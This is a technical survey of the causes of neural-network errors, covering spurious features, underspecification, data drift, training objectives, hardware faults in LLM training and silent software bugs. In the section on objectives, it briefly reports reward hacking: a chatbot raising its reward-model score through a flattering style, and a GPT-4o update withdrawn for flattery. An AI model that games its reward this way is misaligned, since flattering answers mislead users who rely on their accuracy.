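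Researchers, including Creager (2023) in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, study this effect with coloured handwritten digits. Colour usually agrees with the label in the training data, but the relationship reverses in the test data. Researchers also make some labels wrong on purpose. If 25% of the labels are wrong, a network that recognises every digit's shape can match only 75% of the training labels. Colour matches more of them, so relying on colour gives a lower training loss but causes errors on the test data.

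According to *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025), language models can similarly learn to associate a subject area with the grammatical patterns common in texts about it, and these patterns sometimes override the meaning of a request. In an experiment with artificial training data, this association lowered the mean score of OLMo-2 models (1 to 13 billion weights) on questions about entities to 0.51. The effect also appeared in larger models, including GPT-4o, on part of an existing collection of instructions.

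Developers can check whether a network relies on such a feature by changing it and leaving everything else alone. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network detected a monkey as a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto the picture. Most photographs of guitars presumably also show people. The test shows that the network's answer depends on the guitar, but developers still need to count how often the feature and the label occur together in the training data and in use.

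### Models that fit equally well and behave differently

The two four-point networks had the same loss but gave opposite answers at the origin. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues showed that full-sized networks have a similar problem. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score about equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on other data.

They reason that if the data make a wrong feature, such as the surgical ink, the best predictor, repeated training should produce the same defect each time. But if several features predict the label equally well, the loss does not favor any of them. Which one the network uses can then depend on the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

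The 50 ResNet-50 networks differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on unaltered pictures but 2.4 points on pixelated ones. Higher accuracy on unaltered pictures did not reliably predict higher accuracy on altered ones, so developers could not have used it to choose the most robust network. D'Amour and colleagues also tested the networks on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions. Two of the networks disagreed on about 51% of these pictures, compared with about 25% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes.

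However, the seed explains only a small part of the lost accuracy. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, far more than the networks' accuracies differed from one another. For these pictures, the lack of similar training examples probably mattered much more than the choice among equally good models.

Language models also vary with the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to the next piece of text. Larger models became more alike late in training, but smaller ones never did, and predictions of rare words agreed less than those of common ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs and found some outliers. Its models had 14 million to 410 million weights, far fewer than a current chatbot has. Training a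 large commercial model dozens of times would be very expensive, so the evidence about such models is only indirect.

Developers can confirm underspecification by retraining the model several times with different seeds. Underspecification is a cause if only some of the resulting models make the error, even though their ordinary test scores are the same. If all of them make the error, developers should look first for a cause that the training runs share.

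### A world that changed after collection

A network's weights normally stay fixed after training, while the world keeps changing. Electric scooters were once new to city streets, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector trained without examples of them to classify their riders as pedestrians. In an invented example, a detector correctly predicts the movement of 99% of pedestrians but only 60% of scooter riders. If riders grow from none to 5% of the people it encounters, its overall error rate rises from 1% to about 3%, although neither the network nor the car has changed.

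Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models*, distinguish two kinds of change. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, as with the scooters. In *concept drift*, the right answer changes:

$$P_{\text{old}}(Y \mid X) \neq P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here *X* is the input and *Y* is the label. Goswami and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose definition has changed over time. A patient's old measurements are still valid, but the old label may now be wrong.

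A study that Shah and colleagues cite found evidence of such ageing in tools that detect duplicate bug reports. Researchers had evaluated most of these tools only on data up to January 2014, and the tools performed significantly worse on newer reports.

Developers can check whether the world has changed over time by running an unchanged model on examples sorted by date. If accuracy stays steady until a certain month and then falls, and the sensors and surrounding software stayed the same, they should suspect such a change. Retraining on recent examples should then restore accuracy. To tell whether the inputs changed or the correct labels for them did, developers can ask experts to relabel old examples by today's rules. Many changed labels would suggest concept drift.

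### An objective that rewards something else

Standard losses do not take account of how much harm an error causes. Abrecht and colleagues point out that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck, but the usual loss makes no such distinction. Developers can multiply the loss on each example by a severity weight $s_i$:

$$L_s(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

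In the earlier example, ten missed pedestrians in snow added less than 0.0005 to the average loss over 100,000 pictures. With a severity weight of 1,000 each, they would add about 0.46, so correcting them would lower the loss much more. The weighting could also make the network detect pedestrians who are not there and cause unnecessary braking, so developers have to test what else it changes.

Chatbot developers often use a second network, called a *reward model*, as part of the training objective. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers, and the developers train the chatbot to get higher scores. If the reward model gives high scores to a pleasant style, the chatbot can raise its score by adopting that style without becoming more accurate. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too flattering to users.

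*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that reward models are better at judging style than factual knowledge. One reward model's judgments matched 78% of the wrong labels the analysis detected in test data, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the test, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that kind of test. These results cover only the reward models, so they do not show that chatbots trained with them became less accurate. A direct test would train two chatbots from the same starting point, changing only the reward, and compare their errors.

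### Errors that more data cannot remove

Some errors remain because the input does not determine the answer. Suppose a car's camera sees a parked van, and in three of every 100 such scenes a child is standing behind it. If the pictures look the same with and without the child, the best the network can do is give "child" a probability of 0.03. Its average loss cannot fall below the following limit, known as the entropy:

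$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\ln P(y \mid x)$$

For probabilities of 0.03 and 0.97, this is about 0.135. Researchers call such uncertainty *aleatoric*. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and suitable data can reduce it. For example, a network trained on very few pictures of parked vans might give the child a probability of 0.2, and training it on more pictures would move that probability towards 0.03.

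The limit applies only to the information the network receives. An earlier picture might show the child walking behind the van, and another sensor might detect what the camera cannot. Abrecht and colleagues warn that one type of sensor may not be enough to detect a largely hidden pedestrian. The car can also slow down near parked vans, which reduces the danger without making the network more accurate.

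ImageNet has a similar limit. Guo counts about 30% of its pictures as correctly labelled but showing several labelled objects. A network cannot always tell which object the annotator chose, even with more training pictures of the same kind. Accepting any object in the picture as a correct answer would solve this problem.

A model's own uncertainty is an unreliable guide here. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examines programming tasks whose descriptions leave the required behaviour open. The researchers asked language models for ten programs per task. On one set of short tasks, all ten behaved identically in 50.3 to 73.0% of cases, depending on the model. A developer who saw ten matching programs might wrongly conclude that the description had only one meaning. Abrecht and colleagues add that a network's estimates of its own uncertainty can be wrong for the same reasons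 as its other answers.

More data can help only if it differs from the old data in the right way. Another million skin photographs with ink around the dangerous spots would leave the network just as dependent on ink. More labels written under the same unclear instructions would repeat the annotators' mistakes. If the training objective is wrong, more data may only make the network meet it more reliably.

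### A wider list of safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues compiled their list of possible sources of error in driving perception from discussions with safety experts. It has fourteen entries in four groups:

| Group | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | A domain too complex to specify fully; incomplete coverage; change over time |
| Data preparation | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; biased data; mismatch between development data and use |
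| Network | Choices made in building the model; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Evaluation | Gaps between intention, specification and implementation; measures that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

Most entries match one of the six causes above or make one harder to detect. Leakage, for instance, occurs when nearly identical pictures from one drive appear in both the training and test data, which can inflate the test score even if the network has learned nothing wrong. Brittleness includes the adversarial examples described earlier.

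The choice of network structure is a more important addition, because a network may be too small to represent the required function even with good data, labels and objectives. Developers could check this by training a larger network on the same data and seeing whether the error disappears. Speed also matters because, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, a late detection can be as harmful as a wrong one. Their list of possible problems does not include how often each one occurs, and it leaves out systems whose outputs affect their later inputs.

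### Failures with several causes

Data, labels and objectives all affect the same weights, so a weakness in one can make a weakness in another more harmful. D'Amour and colleagues found an example in ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease and differed only in the random start of their final training. The networks' scores varied more on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test, even after allowing for the smaller number of pictures. Two of the networks predicted probabilities that were about equally reliable for the four familiar camera types but differed markedly in reliability for the new one. Without pictures from that camera, the training data allowed several solutions, and the random start determined which one each network learned. Adding such pictures might have removed the disagreement between the networks.

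Both the misleading colours and the wrong labels are needed to explain the errors on the coloured digits. When Creager reduced the share of wrong labels below 10%, shape predicted the training labels better than colour did, and ordinary training performed well on the reversed colours. Breaking the link between colour and label would also have prevented the errors.

For reward models, it can be unclear whether the labels or the objective is at fault. According to *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 human preference labels in a test set to be wrong, but all three models used as judges agreed on only 38. If people knowingly preferred a friendly but false answer, the label records their choice correctly, and the mistake is using that choice as a measure of truth.

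Developers can separate combined causes by correcting one at a time and then both together. If correcting either one alone removes the error, both contributed to it. Developers may not be able to correct the earliest cause. For example, the definition of sepsis changed before the labels became outdated, but developers cannot reverse that change, so the earliest correction they can make is to relabel the old records.

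## Hardware faults and the wrong outputs they produce

Better data, labels or objectives cannot correct an error that began in a chip. Engineers sort hardware faults by how long they last. A *transient* fault, such as a bit flipped by cosmic radiation, happens once and leaves the chip undamaged. A *permanent* fault is a lasting defect, such as a wire stuck at 1. An *intermittent* fault comes and goes, often because a lasting defect has an effect only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain numbers. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces lasting defects to flaws that factory tests missed, weak parts that fail early in use, and wear.

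*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fault may have no effect or may crash the program. A fault may also produce a wrong result without raising an alarm, which engineers call *silent data corruption*.

How far the damage spreads depends on where the fault occurs. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every picture until the software reloads the weights, but one in an intermediate value affects only the current picture. A defective arithmetic unit can corrupt any calculation that runs on it, and a bad link can corrupt numbers on their way to other chips. When Tyagi and colleagues simulated the circuits of an NVIDIA processor, a defect in a matrix-multiplication unit produced small patches of wrong values in the results, while a defect in fast on-chip memory corrupted an entire row.

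### What one flipped bit does

The common 32-bit format stores a number as a sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number *E*, and 23 fraction bits that encode a whole number *F*:

$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{F}{2^{23}}\right)$$

For 0.5, *s* and *F* are zero and *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 128 to *E*, so the number becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the number by only 0.5 × 2⁻²³, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

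| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

Most of these changes are harmless in a large network. A flip in the fraction changes one weight by at most half its value, and a flip that shrinks a weight almost to zero removes one of millions of terms. The network's label depends only on which class has the highest score, so a small disturbance changes the label only when the top two scores are nearly tied. But the highest exponent bit is zero in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all trained weights, so flipping it makes the weight enormous.

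### Supervising activation ranges

In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) studied how to protect image networks from hardware faults. They flipped one random bit per picture in ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. A flip in a weight turned a correct label into a wrong one in 1.8 to 2.4% of cases, and a flip in an intermediate value did so in 1.3 to 1.6%. The highest exponent bit accounted for over 99% of the label changes from weight flips, and the fraction bits accounted for none. About 3.1% of random flips (one in 32) land on the highest exponent bit, so more than half of the weight flips there changed the label.

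An *activation* is a value that one layer of a network passes to the next. Geissler and colleagues ran training pictures through undamaged networks and recorded the largest activation at many points to use as limits. In ResNet-50, these limits lay between 1 and 45. They added layers that compare each activation with its limit while the network is in use. One version, called Clipper, replaces any value outside the limits with zero.

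In about 99% or more of the cases where a bit flip changed the label, at least one activation went outside its limits. In tests with flips only in the sign and exponent bits, the protection method Clipper reduced the share of changed labels to about 1% or less, at least 38 times lower than without protection. In a test on traffic-camera pictures, the most common dangerous confusion after a weight flip was a pedestrian labelled as a car. Clipper and a similar method prevented over 99% of those confusions.

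Range supervision depends on faults producing abnormally large values. Geissler and colleagues tested bit flips in memory but not defective arithmetic units, whose wrong results may stay within the limits. When a network misses a pedestrian in snow, its activations may also be ordinary in size, and range supervision would then not detect the error.

### Faults during the training of language models

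A hardware fault during training can put a wrong number into the model's weights. The damage remains even when the model later runs on perfect chips, which makes it hard to classify (a later section discusses this).

A training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's outputs and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss changes with each weight, called the *gradient*. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. They used a single GPU, the type of processor used for most training. Its numbers were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits.

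Only exponent flips had a measurable effect. Flips in the forward pass rarely changed the final loss, while some in the backward pass raised it considerably. More frequent flips raised the loss more. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of about 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a damaging flip at every step, and 4.77 with one in every ten steps. With one in every thousand steps, the effect was indistinguishable from normal variation.

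Altenbernd and colleagues also found a flaw in *gradient clipping*, a common safeguard that shrinks an overlong gradient *g* to a maximum length τ:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{\tau}{\lVert g \rVert}\, g \qquad \text{if } \lVert g \rVert > \tau$$

If a fault makes the gradient's length infinite, the factor τ/∞ is zero, and the program discards everything it learned from that batch. Large training runs combine gradients from thousands of GPUs, so one faulty chip could waste a training step on all of them. Altenbernd and colleagues did not test this on several GPUs.

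Their own defence checks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeats the step when it finds one. They tested it over 10,000 steps with a fault about once every 100 steps. Without the defence, the final loss of the smallest model rose from 3.50 to 3.61, and each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. With the defence, all three models matched their fault-free loss, and training was about 1% slower. The researchers switched the fault off while the program repeated a step, which favoured the defence, since a real defect might corrupt the repeated step too.

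### Lasting damage behind a normal loss

Tyagi and colleagues studied lasting defects. They collected over 6,000 patterns of wrong results from their circuit simulation and replayed patterns of this kind on one of 16 GPUs while training two versions of GPT-2, an older language model, with 124 and 355 million weights. They completed 7,664 training runs and compared the final *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, with that of fault-free runs. The smaller model had these outcomes in three number formats:

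| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, 5 for the exponent) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, 8 for the exponent) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Across both models and all formats, 57 to 76% of runs ended with a normal perplexity. These shares depend on the mix of fault rates tested, so they do not predict the share in a data centre. Faults in up to 1% of steps made no clear difference to perplexity, but rates of 5% and above did. Even when the defect took effect at every opportunity, the median perplexity in FP16 was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults. However, the worst 5% of those results were 192 or higher.

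In some runs, the loss curve looked the same as in a fault-free run while the weights moved steadily away from the fault-free weights. Different weights alone don't prove damage, since healthy runs with different random seeds also end with different weights. But Tyagi and colleagues also tested the larger GPT-2 on questions about children's books and on ambiguous pronouns, and models whose loss had looked normal, or had recovered after a spike, scored lower than fault-free models. This evidence comes from one small model in one number format. If it holds for larger models, developers could release a damaged model whose training loss looked normal.

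Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, located one source of such hidden damage. They injected transient faults into two language models with 124 and 135 million weights. In 1% of training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values in one component. They compared the largest rise in loss, and the rise that remained at the end, with the variation among fault-free runs.

Among faults in the forward pass, those in *queries* and *keys* did the most lasting damage. A language model compares these two sets of numbers to decide how much each earlier word should influence the current one. Corrupting them barely changed the loss at the time but left the largest difference at the end of training. Faults in most other components caused larger spikes that faded. An operator who reacts only to spikes would therefore miss the query and key faults.

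The three studies disagree about how well the forward pass tolerates faults. Altenbernd and colleagues found it fairly robust, but Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in its outputs were among the most likely to crash training. The disagreement may arise because the experiments corrupted very different amounts of data, from one chosen bit in the inputs of a multiplication to structured patterns across many results. They also differed in the amount of training. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a study in IEEE Micro that trained models on real defective hardware, reports that the effect of corruption depends strongly on how stable the training is.

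### Comparing the defences

Xia and colleagues combine three defences. They compute queries and keys twice, compare the size of the other components' outputs across GPUs, and multiply gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass. The multiplication helps because flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges a number, while flipping it from 1 to 0 shrinks it. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the gradient is 2⁻⁵ and its exponent is 01111010, so flipping the same bit divides it by 65,536. The program divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before it updates the weights. The highest exponent bit is still zero after scaling, so a flip there remains dangerous.

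They compared this combination with earlier methods on a network with the structure of Llama 3.2-1B, Meta's language model with a billion weights, starting from random weights. Each fault corrupted either 10 or 100,000 values:

| Defence | Added time | Rise in perplexity, 10 values | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.04 | training diverged |
| Check for infinite or undefined numbers | about 0% | 4.04 | 28.60 |
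| Checksums inside attention | 7.65% | 4.07 | 25.40 |
| Check on the size of updates | 12.10% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC's combination | 1.65% | about 0 | 0.17 |

The update-size check comes from Altenbernd and colleagues, who had measured an overhead of about 1% and complete recovery. Xia and colleagues tested it in a different set-up and against different faults, to compare it with their own method. Someone independent should repeat the comparison before operators rely on it.

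TrainSDC's alarms also missed many faults. In the forward pass of the Llama network, they caught 43% of the faults that corrupted 10 values and 86% of those that corrupted 100,000. They caught every fault in the queries and keys. Scaling the gradients provided most of the protection against small faults, and on its own it cut the rise in perplexity from 4.04 to 0.07. On a second network, Qwen3-0.6B, the combination worked about as well but added 6.76% to the training time.

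### How often operators find such faults

The newest field data come from ByteDance, where Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found 18 incidents of silent data corruption and 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of training, as described in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. That is about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Altenbernd and colleagues cite similar older figures. Meta reported six incidents in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one every week or two for its Gemini models. These figures count only incidents that someone noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

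All 18 of ByteDance's incidents came from lasting defects, but none of the defective chips malfunctioned every time. Engineers ran the same small training job 50 times on one of them, and the loss diverged once. The transient faults in Xia and colleagues' experiments are therefore a less realistic model of the dangerous faults, though an intermittent defect can look transient from one step to the next.

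In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's data centres. Tests before deployment revealed only a quarter of the defects. Another quarter appeared within two months of use, and 40% after about a year, which suggests ageing. When the engineers repeated the workload that had raised suspicion, some chips gave a wrong result every time, and others did so about once in 100 million attempts.

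Hardware failures that stop a job are much more common than silent corruption, which Zheng and colleagues put at roughly 1.4% of the hardware failures in Meta's run. Xie and colleagues cite a training deployment on 32,000 GPUs with 678 unexpected interruptions. Memory faults, failed connections inside servers and timeouts in communication between GPUs accounted for half of the interruptions. These rates are for data-centre chips under heavy load for months, and a car's chip could have quite different rates.

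### Error-correcting memory, checksums and duplicate execution

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The usual version can correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two. It can miss three or more, and it doesn't protect data while a chip is calculating or while the data crosses an unprotected link. If an arithmetic unit computes 7 instead of 5, the memory will store the 7 without detecting an error. The check bits also take up space and computation, so some devices protect only part of their memory.

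A checksum can test the calculation itself. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. The chip can get the same sums with less computation by first adding up the rows of the second matrix, which gives 11 and 15, and then multiplying the first matrix by those sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault turns the 22 into 26, the first row of the result adds up to 45, which doesn't match the 41 from this calculation.

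In low-precision training, rounding also makes the sums differ slightly, which can hide a fault. Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, reduces this problem by adding up the results in 32-bit precision inside the chip, before the chip rounds them to 16 bits. When the remaining difference looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats part of the calculation during idle moments and reports a fault only if the repeat confirms it. Running AEGIS on about 10,000 GPUs slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it checks just a sample of some calculations.

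Checksums miss two errors that cancel in the same sum, errors smaller than the tolerance, and errors in most operations other than matrix products. They also miss wrong inputs, because the sums agree when both calculations use the same wrong weight. The weight may have been corrupted before the chip read it, or training may have produced a wrong value because the data contained no snow.

Duplicate execution can check any operation, but computing everything twice roughly doubles the work. Many training programs already repeat some computation, because they save memory by discarding intermediate values and computing them again for the backward pass. AEGIS uses this repetition by comparing short fingerprints of the two results. Zheng and colleagues found that taking fingerprints only where GPUs exchange data caused a 4.3% slowdown, while taking them after every operation caused a 684% slowdown.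 Heavy monitoring also made the faults in two defective GPUs harder to detect by lowering their error rate, probably because it changed the timing.

Running a computation twice and comparing the results works as a check only if healthy hardware gives exactly the same result both times. This is difficult because rounding depends on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) gives 0. Engineers therefore have to fix the order of every sum. Zheng and colleagues did this with less than 0.01% change in training speed. A chip that produces the same error both times still passes the check, so running the second computation on a different chip gives better protection.

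### Signs of a hardware cause

The strongest sign of a hardware fault is an error that occurs on one device but not on others running the same calculation. If every car misses the same object in the same image, a random fault is very unlikely, though a design defect shared by all the chips could still be responsible. A correct result on the suspect device is only weak evidence that the device works. A chip that corrupts one run in 50 will pass ten test runs in a row about 82% of the time. Engineers therefore need to choose carefully which calculation to replay and how many times to repeat it.

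Errors that occur at different points in repeated runs also suggest a hardware fault. ByteDance's engineers restarted one training job ten times from the same saved state. The loss spiked in the first two runs and not in the next two, then spiked again in later runs at different steps. A software bug would usually cause an error at the same point each time. But software that adds numbers in a varying order can also produce different results from run to run, so this sign is reliable only after engineers have removed such variation.

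Extremely large numbers are less conclusive. Altenbernd and colleagues consider a sudden, very large jump in the scores that compare queries and keys a strong sign of corruption, because these scores change smoothly in normal training. But spikes in the loss or the gradient can come from ordinary training instability. Normal-looking numbers do not rule out a fault, since one of ByteDance's defective GPUs made errors averaging less than 0.001.

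An alarm from error-correcting memory is direct evidence of a memory fault, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the hardware is sound. On the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, memory-error counts, clock speeds and temperatures gave no warning. Standard hardware tests also miss many defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic stress tests missed over 60% of them, while Lei and colleagues report that a commercial diagnostic suite found about 70%.

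A hardware fault can cause a crash that looks like a software bug. In one of ByteDance's cases, a defective GPU corrupted a table that assigned pieces of text to different parts of a model. The program stopped several lines later, in correct code, with an error message about mismatched sizes. In such cases engineers usually look for a software bug first, and Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often search for days or weeks before they suspect the chip.

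## Software bugs that look like poor learning

Developers can also mistake a bug in the training program for poor learning. Many bugs in ordinary software stop the program or produce an obviously wrong result. A training program with a bug often runs to the end and produces a working model, because training adjusts the weights to suit whatever the program computes. The model may be only slightly worse than it should be, so its developers may blame the data.

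### How training makes up for a bug

Suppose a program fits a straight line, wx + b, to three examples: y is 3 at x = 1, 5 at x = 2 and 7 at x = 3. The right answer is w = 2 and b = 1. But the programmer forgot to put b on the list of numbers that training updates, so b stays at zero. Training then finds the best w with b at zero, which is about 2.43. If w also started at zero, the average squared error falls from 27.7 to 0.14.

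| x | Correct value | Faulty program's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not in the data) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.86 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.29 |
| 10 (not in the data) | 21 | 24.29 |

The loss has fallen by over 99%, which looks like successful training. In this example the lowest possible loss is zero, so the remaining 0.14 is suspicious. With real data, nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The largest errors also lie outside the range of the training examples, where developers would expect errors from missing data.

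The weights alone don't show that there is a bug. If the developers had deliberately chosen a line through the origin, correct code would have produced the same w and the same errors, and the cause would have been a poor choice of model.

Some bugs change training only a little. In plain gradient descent, for example, a bug that doubles every gradient has the same effect as doubling the step size. The model might train slightly faster or slightly worse.

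Engineers call a bug *silent* if it gives wrong results without a crash or an error message. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) lists several that occur in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. A programmer may define a layer that the model never uses, or confuse the examples in a batch with successive moments in time. A programmer may also replace the model's last layer after creating the *optimiser*, the part of the program that updates the weights. The optimiser then keeps the old layer on its list and never updates the new one. In such cases the loss still falls somewhat, and developers may notice the bug only after days of computation, or never.

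### A digit classifier trained by a faulty program

Nakajima (2019), in *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software*, compared two programs that train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The first was probably correct, and the second was a copy with a deliberate bug. Both trained their networks on the 60,000 MNIST training images and tested them on another 10,000. The first program's network was more than 95% accurate on both sets. The buggy program's loss curve was almost the same, and its accuracy was indistinguishable.

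To tell the programs apart, Nakajima made a distorted version of the training data for each one. For a picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the method searches for a new picture $x$ that makes this sum small:

$$\ell\big(f(x; w),\, y_i\big) + \lambda\, d(x, x_i)$$

The first term is small when the trained network confidently gives the correct label. The second term measures how far the new picture is from the original, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The search resembles the one for adversarial examples, except that its target is the correct label.

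Each program then trained a new network on its own distorted pictures. On the ordinary test pictures, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for the sound program and about 40 for the faulty one. A test picture typically left almost 20% of the hidden units inactive in the sound program's network and about 60% in the faulty program's. The faulty program's network had apparently reached the same score with far fewer units active on each picture.

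Nakajima tested only one bug, did not describe it, and suggested a dividing line of 20 points after seeing both results. A developer would also find it hard to interpret a figure such as 60% inactive units without a correct program for comparison. Still, the experiment shows that a bug can considerably change a network while leaving its loss and accuracy almost unchanged.

### Why developers look elsewhere first

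*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) explains how bugs that look like poor learning can survive for years. A wrong gradient can make learning stall, but so can noisy data, an unsuitable model, a poor search method or numerical instability. These other causes are so common that people often assume one of them is responsible. The paper gives an example from Theano, an early deep-learning library that had been in development for almost ten years. A user reported a model whose loss kept diverging in the middle of training. Theano's developers agreed that an implementation error was the most likely cause only after various experiments and comparisons with other systems, and they had not found the error when the paper was written.

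They also describe a programmer who replaces a slow calculation with a formula worked out by hand and gets one sign wrong. In one dimension, for a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the correct formula is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + \mu^2 + \ln 2\pi\right)$$

The programmer writes −μ² instead of +μ². With σ = 1 and μ = 1, the program computes −0.92 instead of −1.92. The two formulas agree when μ = 0, so a test with that value would miss the error. The only symptom is disappointing experimental results, and the programmer rules out many other explanations before checking the formula.

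Their remedy is to prove that the program is correct. They used Lean, a *proof assistant*, in which developers write a program, state a theorem about it and build a proof that the computer checks. Their small example is the function softplus, ln(1 + eˣ). A programmer claims that its slope is 1/(1 + eˣ). As the proof proceeds, Lean reduces the claim to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$$

This is false for almost every x, so the proof cannot succeed. The right-hand side is the correct slope, so the programmer can use it to repair the code.

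Selsam and colleagues used the same method to build Certigrad, a system for training networks that contain random steps. Because of the randomness, the computed gradient varies from run to run. The researchers proved that its average equals the true gradient of the average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{computed gradient}\big] = \nabla_w\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}\big]$$

While working on Certigrad, its developers found two of their own mistakes in a short piece of code that stored results for reuse. Certigrad trained a network on MNIST as well as Google's TensorFlow library did, but each pass through the data took 7% longer.

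The theorem holds for real numbers with unlimited precision, but the computer rounds its numbers. Certigrad also passes its matrix calculations to Eigen for speed, a separate library that the researchers did not verify. The proof also depends on mathematical facts that they assumed. For example, anyone who assumes that x/x = 1 without excluding zero can prove any statement. Selsam and colleagues argue that rounding errors are a well-understood and separate problem, and that developers could verify the library too.

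Even a complete proof would cover only what the theorem states. Certigrad computes the right gradient for the loss that the developers wrote, even if that loss or the training data doesn't suit the task.

### Checks that need no answer key

Proofs take a lot of work, so most developers rely on tests. An ordinary software test compares the program's output with a known correct answer. Nobody knows in advance which weights a training program should produce, so developers need tests that don't require a known answer.

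One such test compares the program's gradient with a direct measurement. The developer moves a number slightly up and slightly down, and sees how much the function changes:

$$f'(x) \approx \frac{f(x+h) - f(x-h)}{2h}$$

This is called a *finite difference*. For softplus at x = 1, with h = 0.1, it gives 0.731. The wrong formula above gives 0.269, so the test detects the mistake. At x = 0 the correct and wrong formulas both give 0.5, so developers should test several randomly chosen points. They also have to choose h carefully, because a large h makes the estimate inaccurate, while a very small one makes the program subtract two almost equal numbers and lose precision. Gwardys's tool reduces this loss of precision by running the test on a copy of the model that uses 64-bit numbers.

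The test needs two evaluations of the loss for every weight it checks, so it is practical only for small models or a sample of weights. It also checks the gradient only against the loss as coded, so a correct gradient of the wrong loss passes. The straight-line program would pass too, because it computes the gradient for b correctly but then doesn't use it.

*Overfitting a tiny dataset* tests more of the program at once. A network with many weights should be able to memorise a few examples, so the loss on them should fall almost to zero. In the straight-line program it stops at 0.14, although a line fits the three examples exactly. The test would miss this bug if it used only the first example, because the faulty program would reach w = 3 and a loss of zero. Gwardys's tool would also miss it with the default pass mark, which is a fall to 10% of the initial loss, because the faulty program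 gets down to about 0.5%. A separate check in the same tool, for whether every trainable weight is on the optimiser's list, would find the bug immediately.

A program that attaches labels to the wrong pictures can also pass the overfitting test, because large networks can memorise random labels. A program that swaps the red and blue channels during training but not in the car can pass it too.

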